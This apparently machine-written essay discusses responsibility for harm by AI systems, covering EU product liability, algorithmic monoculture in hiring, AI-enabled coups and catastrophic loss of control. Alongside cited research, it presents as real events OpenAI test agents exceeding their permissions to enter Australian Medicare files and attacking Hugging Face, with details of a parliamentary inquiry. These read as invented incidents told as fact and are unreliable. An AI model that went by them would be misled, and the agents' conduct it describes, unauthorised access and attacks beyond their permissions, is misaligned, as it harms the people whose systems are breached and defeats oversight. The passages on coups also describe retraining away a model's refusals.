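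The delay in reporting the breach matters more than the damage it did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the breach happened on 18 June and OpenAI learned of it in August. The company told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by writing to a publicly listed email address. Kwon apologised at the start of his evidence and said the company should have handled its responsibilities better.

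One of the two things Kwon apologised for was the delay, which people had decided on, so there is no responsibility gap. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explained that staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first and had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" to raise with their technical counterparts. He could admit this, give the reasons and promise to do better. The company had already told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

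The breach itself looks more like the kind of case Matthias describes. Presumably nobody at OpenAI foresaw that a question about skin medicines would lead an agent into Medicare's files. But the company could have foreseen that an agent with internet access might exceed its permissions when it got stuck. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. This makes it hard to claim that nobody could have had more control, though it doesn't prove that the company was careless in June, since people often improve their precautions after an accident that they couldn't reasonably have prevented.

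The Australians also depended on the company to learn of the breach. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed it "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't emailed the agency. Sparrow writes that the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who was responsible and why. A company may be able to explain why more fully than a human culprit could, because it has records of what its agent did, but it can also keep those records to itself. List supports a proposal to fit autonomous systems with an "ethical black box", like an aircraft's flight recorder. This would help victims only if somebody other than the company could open it. The Australian government is considering a rule that would force companies to report such incidents, and OpenAI says it would welcome one.

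Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, declined to attend. The Straits Times treats this partly as a matter of publicity, but his absence also affects what the apology can achieve. A company's apology depends on the speaker having the authority to make commitments for the company and, for many listeners, on the most powerful person being willing to face them. Kwon was senior enough to promise changes, but neither he nor Altman could have offered remorse from the agent itself. The government had no injured patients to comfort, so that remorse probably mattered much less to it than prompt notice would have.

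### What people ask a machine to do

The chance that nobody will answer for a machine's conduct can also affect what people tell it to do. Köbis and colleagues tested this in 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). In the main task, people reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could make money by lying.

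Some participants made the reports themselves, and about 95% of them were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a program by writing rules for what to report for each number on the die, choosing examples for the program to learn from, or setting a goal for it somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit. About 75% of those who wrote rules were honest, compared with only 12 to 16% of those who set a goal. Dishonesty also rose among those who chose training examples, and the pattern held when participants could choose whether to delegate.

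A possible explanation is that people have to write the lie down when they give the program a rule, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", but not when they give it a goal. If they move a dial towards profit, they can leave the program to work out that profit requires lying. People who would feel guilty about telling the lie themselves may feel much less guilty about moving the dial.

When participants instead wrote instructions in ordinary language, they didn't consistently ask a machine to cheat more than they asked a person to. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from being able to ask for a result without specifying the means, and not simply from using a machine. Human bosses have long done this too, by setting a sales target that staff can reach only by misleading customers and not asking how they reached it. But the boss has to find staff who will go along with this, and one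 of them may later tell an inquiry what the boss must have known. Anyone with a program that accepts goals can do the same without such staff. The die-roll game had small stakes and no identifiable victim, so it can't show how many people would set such a goal if a patient might be hurt.

People can exploit a responsibility gap that they see in advance, so the results count against treating such gaps purely as bad luck. If the participants had written rules, the dishonest ones would have left a record of what they wanted. Because they chose a goal instead, they could tell themselves, and perhaps others, that the program had made the choice.

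### How the law avoids the machine's mind

In most claims for compensation, courts ask about the product or the people behind it, so they rarely have to decide whether a machine meant to do something or could have known better.

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The European Union has had such a law since 1985, and a revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The new directive explicitly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. In the lawsuits over ChatGPT, by contrast, the two sides are still arguing about whether it is a product.

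The directive comes close to answering Matthias. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Courts can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant can show that it is likely. So the parents of the child injured by the robot dog wouldn't have to explain how the dog learned to gallop.

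However, strict liability doesn't make manufacturers pay for every injury. A product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A court might decide that a dosing program with five dangerous errors in a million doses meets that standard, and then the five patients would get nothing from the manufacturer under the directive. A manufacturer can also generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. List suggests a broader form of strict liability for systems that can't yet be responsible agents, under which owners or operators would pay for any harm the system did. That would cover the five patients, and insurance would spread the cost.

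The directive also leaves out many kinds of harm. Individuals can claim compensation under it only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It would not have helped Shambaugh with his reputation or the Australian government with its statistics portal. A woman rejected by a hiring program because of her sex would also need a different law.

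The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022. Claimants would still have had to show that somebody was at fault, but courts could then have presumed that the fault led to what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims based on fault therefore remain mostly a matter for national law.

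Even those claims don't require a theory of the machine's mind. Courts judge negligence by comparing what someone did with what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of what the defendant was thinking. List reports a reviewer's suggestion that they could judge a machine's conduct in the same way, and make whoever deployed it pay if it acted unreasonably, much as employers pay for their employees' mistakes. The court would hold the machine's behaviour to a standard without blaming the machine.

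Responsibility is harder to settle in criminal law, because most serious crimes require a guilty mind. This causes little difficulty when a person deliberately uses a machine to commit a crime. Someone who sends a small child to steal a purse is guilty of the theft, although the child isn't, and a court can treat someone who uses a program to steal in the same way. It is harder to convict someone who only set a goal, because a prosecutor would have to show that the person knew what the program was likely to do, and a vague instruction helps to conceal that knowledge.

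The Medicare breach could raise the harder problem of an act that no person intended. The Australian government is considering whether the breach broke the law. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to restricted data, but the offender must intend the access and know that it is unauthorised. The agent may have met a formal test of intention, since it seems to have entered the system to get the figures. But it isn't a legal person, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew about the access at the time. The Code lets a court attribute intention to a company if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. To use that provision, a prosecutor would need evidence about how OpenAI's managers treated earlier warnings, but wouldn't have to prove what the agent understood.

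## Whether copying, speed and the absence of human refusal make the harm different

A claim about a faulty dose usually concerns one patient, but the same program may have given the same wrong dose in 400 hospitals within an hour, and none of its copies would have stopped. Some writers think harm by machines is distinctive because a program can repeat one error everywhere, replace people who might have refused to help, and finish before anyone has time to stop it. These features seem only to make harm larger or more likely. They make it different in kind only if an important difference remains when we compare it with equally damaging harm done by people.

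### Ten employers and one model

Suppose ten employers each reject 30% of applicants. If they judge independently, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.3 to the tenth power, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is 30%, because they all reject the same people. Computer scientists call this shared use of one model algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a field of identical plants that one disease can wipe out.

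There are also cases in between, in which the employers divide themselves equally among a few models. If different models make unrelated decisions, the results are:

| Separate judges or models | People rejected by all ten employers, per million applicants |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 2,430 |
| 2 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 |

The employers send out 3 million rejections in every row, so sharing a model only changes who receives them. Whether sharing does more harm depends on how the harm from one person's rejections adds up. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) argues for a threshold, where one rejection does not harm someone who has enough other options, but losing every option does. If only rejection by every employer does harm, and it lowers a person's welfare by 30 points, the total loss is 180 points with ten independent judges and 9 million with the shared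 model.

Each copy of the dosing program injures a different patient, so the losses only add up, as they would if 400 nurses made the same mistake. Copying does more than multiply the harm when the same person keeps encountering the copies, or when all the copies fail at once and no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

Human employers' decisions are not really independent either. Bommasani and colleagues point out that hiring managers often want the same sort of person and share the same prejudices. But they also cite a study in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could still do better at another.

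### How alike different models are

Employers could avoid the problem by buying different models only if those models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they often make the same ones. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. The more accurate the models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when the models came from different companies.

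Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against job descriptions, and simulated a market in which each of 20 firms interviews its top quarter of applicants. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% of applicants would get no interview. The figure fell to about 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen model, but it would be only about 0.3% if the firms chose applicants at random.

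Some of those people may have been poor candidates for the job. To separate agreement about merit from shared bias, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten language models on pairs of invented candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They counted a candidate as shut out if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the rival. If each model had independently been equally likely to prefer either candidate, about 1% of candidates would have been shut out.

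It happened to 5.6% when the models had only learned to predict text, and to 17.3% after the further training that turns them into assistants. Bone and colleagues attribute most of the increase to the models judging qualifications better. That may be right, but their measures of how well a candidate fitted the job explained only 16.5% of the variation in the trained models' choices. The models may therefore also agree about things that have little to do with merit.

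The trained models shut out older candidates more often than younger ones (20.1% versus 14.5%). These were fairly small, openly available models that read short profiles, so we can't infer from these figures how many real applicants lose out. But they do suggest that firms using different products could still reject the same older applicant.

Sharing parts doesn't always make models fail the same people more often. When Bommasani and colleagues trained several simple models on data about the same people instead of different people from the same pool, accuracy hardly changed, but the models usually failed the same individuals more often. The researchers expected the same result when models for different tasks shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular jobs. But in tests on photographs of faces, the failures of models built from scratch overlapped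 the most. The researchers also found much more overlap in failures for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that only compared groups could miss someone whom every model rejects.

### When a better program makes hiring worse

A shared hiring program can harm employers as well as a few applicants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can lose even if the program is more accurate than any of their recruiters and nothing unexpected happens.

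Suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, and only Ana is any good. A human recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The program ranks her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked applicant still available on its own list.

If both firms use the program, one of them hires Ana unless the program ranks her last, so she gets a job 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently assesses the remaining two candidates and picks her 70% of the time, so her total chance is 60% + 40% × 70% = 88%. The less accurate method does better because the second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake.

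Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter, though. These are a firm's chances of hiring Ana:

| The firm uses | The other firm uses the program | The other firm uses a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Its own recruiter | 42.3% | 44.0% |

The program gives each firm a slightly better chance whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance, compared with 44% if both had kept their recruiters.

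The loss in this example is small, and it may be small in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Some applicants gain. In Kim and colleagues' simulations of a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, the people who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model, because the applicants it rated highly could choose among many offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to send many applications. Applying for 30 jobs instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to be hired when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they shared a model.

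Thirty people went without work in every version of that market because there were only 30 jobs. This is a fair objection to the ten-employer example, which doesn't limit the number of offers. But hiring happens more than once. If the same 60 people competed every year and the firms chose at random, each person would have about a 3% chance of missing out five years in a row. If the firms kept the same model and nobody's application changed, the same 30 people would miss out every year.

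### When arbitrary decisions become wrong

Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote *Picking on the Same Person*, and the law professor Deborah Hellman have also argued that repetition can turn an innocent decision into a wrong. In one of their examples, a manager interviews only applicants who wear purple shoelaces. This is silly, but they think it doesn't wrong anyone she turns away. If she had promised to use other criteria, or was using the shoelaces as a cover for racism, the wrong would be the broken promise or the racism. If she is merely bad at picking staff, she is failing to serve her own interests, and she doesn't owe it to the applicants to do that well.

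Their argument about repetition goes roughly like this:

1. Shutting someone out of most jobs or loans does serious damage to that person's life.
2. Damage as serious as this needs a justification.
3. If the criterion is arbitrary, it does not even help employers choose good staff, so it provides no justification.
4. So it can be wrong for a whole industry to use an arbitrary criterion, although it wasn't wrong for one manager.

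Creel and Hellman add that even a useful criterion may not justify an exclusion that is wide enough. They therefore propose breaking up the pattern of exclusion instead of looking for arbitrary rules. Suppose two equally accurate programs each find nine of ten qualified applicants, but one overlooks Alice and the other overlooks Juan. An employer that picked a program at random for each decision would hire equally good people without keeping either Alice or Juan out of work permanently.

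This argument does identify a difference in kind, because the steps together produce a wrong that was absent from each one. But the difference is between scattered and systematic exclusion, and people can exclude systematically without a computer. If employers passed round a typed blacklist that shut out the same 300,000 people as the shared model, those people would be as badly off and would have at least as good a complaint. People can also exclude systematically by accident, for example when a single national exam decides who may enter a profession and the examiners all dislike the same style of handwriting.

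Somebody has to write a blacklist and persuade competitors to honour it, and those people are plainly guilty. But ten employers who each buy the best-selling hiring program can all reject the same applicant without having agreed on anything, and they may not know what the others use. A machine can make systematic exclusion easier and harder to blame on anyone, but the person shut out suffers the same harm.

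### Refusal as a brake

Four hundred nurses would each have had a chance to question a strange dose. People who take part in a crime have a similar chance to object, and large crimes need many participants. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle for anyone trying to seize power. They note that even dictators depend on others, because armies need soldiers and governments need civil servants. If machines could do this work, a small group or even one person could take over a country without those people's cooperation. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and leaders of the companies that build the most advanced AI.

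Suppose a plot needs 200 people, each with a 1% chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%. If machines do all but five of the jobs, the chance rises to 95%. People can also stop a coup by refusing to act once it has begun. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

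People often fail to refuse orders to harm others. In the best-known version of Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, 26 of 40 people obeyed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest setting. The historian Christopher Browning describes a German police battalion that received orders in July 1942 to murder the Jews of Józefów, a Polish village. Its commander offered to excuse older men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of some 500 men stepped forward at once, and the battalion killed around 1,500 people that day.

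The police battalion also shows that one refusal may not stop a plan, although the sum about the 200 plotters assumes it will. Refusal restrains people mainly when a plan depends on secrecy, which a leak can ruin, or on a few skilled helpers, or when so many refuse that nobody can replace them. A coup often meets these conditions, but an open massacre of unarmed villagers may meet none of them, and it goes ahead if the men who refuse are easy to replace.

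Machines can also refuse, since companies train chatbots to turn down requests for help with crimes. A refusal built into a model could stop every copy at once, which no person's conscience can do. So far, though, machines seem more likely than people to comply. In Köbis and colleagues' experiments on delegated dishonesty, language models were much more likely than human helpers to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding prohibitions reduced this but usually didn't eliminate it. Copies of a model also don't always act alike, since at least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face.

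A machine's refusals also depend on whoever trains it. A criminal who rents access to a chatbot has to get round its refusals, but the head of the company that made the chatbot could order engineers to train them away. A little training on bad examples can be enough, as with emergent misalignment. A general can't retrain his officers that quickly, and some of them might report him for trying. So machine refusal protects less well against the insiders Davidson and colleagues are most worried about than against outsiders.

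The engineers who would do the retraining and the officials who have to approve it could still refuse, but this check depends on fewer people, who have to act earlier. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that would strengthen it. AI companies would audit their systems for secret loyalties (hidden tendencies to serve one person's interests) and share their best systems with several parties. Governments would buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. This last proposal resembles the remedy for monoculture and has the same weakness. If models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, they might also be open to the same tricks.

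A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a plotter who replaces an army with machines has to trust them, and has few people left to control them with. The machines might then keep power for themselves, which would make the plan riskier for the plotter but wouldn't help the public.

To apply the equal-damage test, suppose two coups kill the same number of people and take away the same freedoms. One uses 10,000 soldiers and the other uses one general and 10,000 armed drones. More people have done wrong in the first coup, but the victims' losses are the same. The second coup was more likely to succeed because it had no soldiers who might have refused. That matters a great deal for preventing coups, but it doesn't change the harm to the victims.

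Someone could object that the two regimes won't stay equal. A ruler who needs soldiers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them content, which gives ordinary people some power over him. If machines fought his wars and ran his economy, he would no longer have that reason to bargain. Losing that power would be a serious harm to people even if the ruler treated them well. But the harm isn't entirely new. Some rulers have lived on oil revenue and hired foreign guards, and so have needed much less from their subjects. Machines could reduce that need further than any ruler has managed.

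### Harm that finishes before anyone can step in

In August 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital, an American firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings, lost even more through unauthorised bets over about three years. Each dollar lost did the owners the same harm in both cases, but the difference in speed affected other people's chance to intervene. Leeson's managers had three years to check his accounts, while Knight's staff had their best chance to prevent the loss before they switched the software on.

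When nobody can step in during an accident, the duty to prevent it falls on the people who design, test and approve the system beforehand. This changes how we ought to respond, but it doesn't pass the equal-damage test, because it applies to any harm that happens quickly. We already expect engineers to inspect a boiler before it goes into service because nobody can step in once it explodes.

Software can also make harm easier to undo, because one correction can reach every pump. But harm is harder to undo if a company has published a dangerous model for anyone to download, because the company can't recall the copies and the police can't arrest them as they could a person. A published recipe for a poison is equally hard to take back, although a person still has to follow it.

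Nuclear weapons are a more serious comparison. A missile can cross the world in about half an hour and its owner can't call it back, so people have been able to do enormous, irreversible harm quickly for decades. But speed is most dangerous when it leaves no time for a person to refuse. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes, but he correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. If the warning system had been able to launch missiles by itself, his doubts would have made no difference.

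### A catastrophe beyond human control

Some people accept these comparisons but think there is no human counterpart to a disaster in which AI systems with goals of their own kill everyone or take permanent control of the world.

Several human inventions have some of the features that make artificial agents frightening. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but a warhead doesn't plan ahead or resist repair. A bureaucracy can plan, do harm that none of its officials chose, and outlive its founders. But it is usually slow, and it works through people, who can leak its documents or stop carrying out its orders. An invading army plans, resists and kills, but its soldiers need food and sleep, and its commanders eventually die. A machine with a warhead's destructive power, a bureaucracy's persistence and an army's cunning would be new.

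But a new combination need not produce a new kind of harm. Conquerors have destroyed whole peoples, who lost their future as completely as humanity would. The important difference is that outsiders remained who could remember them, shelter survivors or punish the killers, whereas no outsider could help if humanity as a whole lost control. Similarly, rejection by all ten employers is much worse than rejection by nine. People could also cause the same loss without AI, for instance by releasing an engineered disease that killed everyone. So the claim that such a catastrophe would be unlike anything in history is plausible, but the reason is that the loss would be total and permanent, whether people or machines caused it.

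Other critics doubt that AI belongs in this discussion at all. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as a separate species and compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also call normal despite their huge effects. They use "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and advice about how to treat it. Their case relies partly on how slowly inventions spread. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building useful products and from their wider adoption, and points to a big gap between models and products. A dosing program that works in a laboratory still needs approval, contracts, staff training and insurance before it can run a pump in 400 hospitals, and somebody can refuse it at each stage.

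Narayanan and Kapoor advise policymakers to reduce uncertainty and make society resilient, according to a reply by oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*. They think that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. The reply objects that a slow start doesn't show that a technology is like earlier ones. That seems right. We can learn from slow adoption how long we have to prepare, but little about how fast a system can act once it is running.

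Slow adoption also offers no protection against systems that do harm before anybody adopts them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under test at OpenAI, so no customer had had the chance to reject them. But OpenAI was able to deactivate the model behind most of the attack, as we would expect after an accident with a normal technology, so the incident isn't evidence that a machine has permanently escaped human control.
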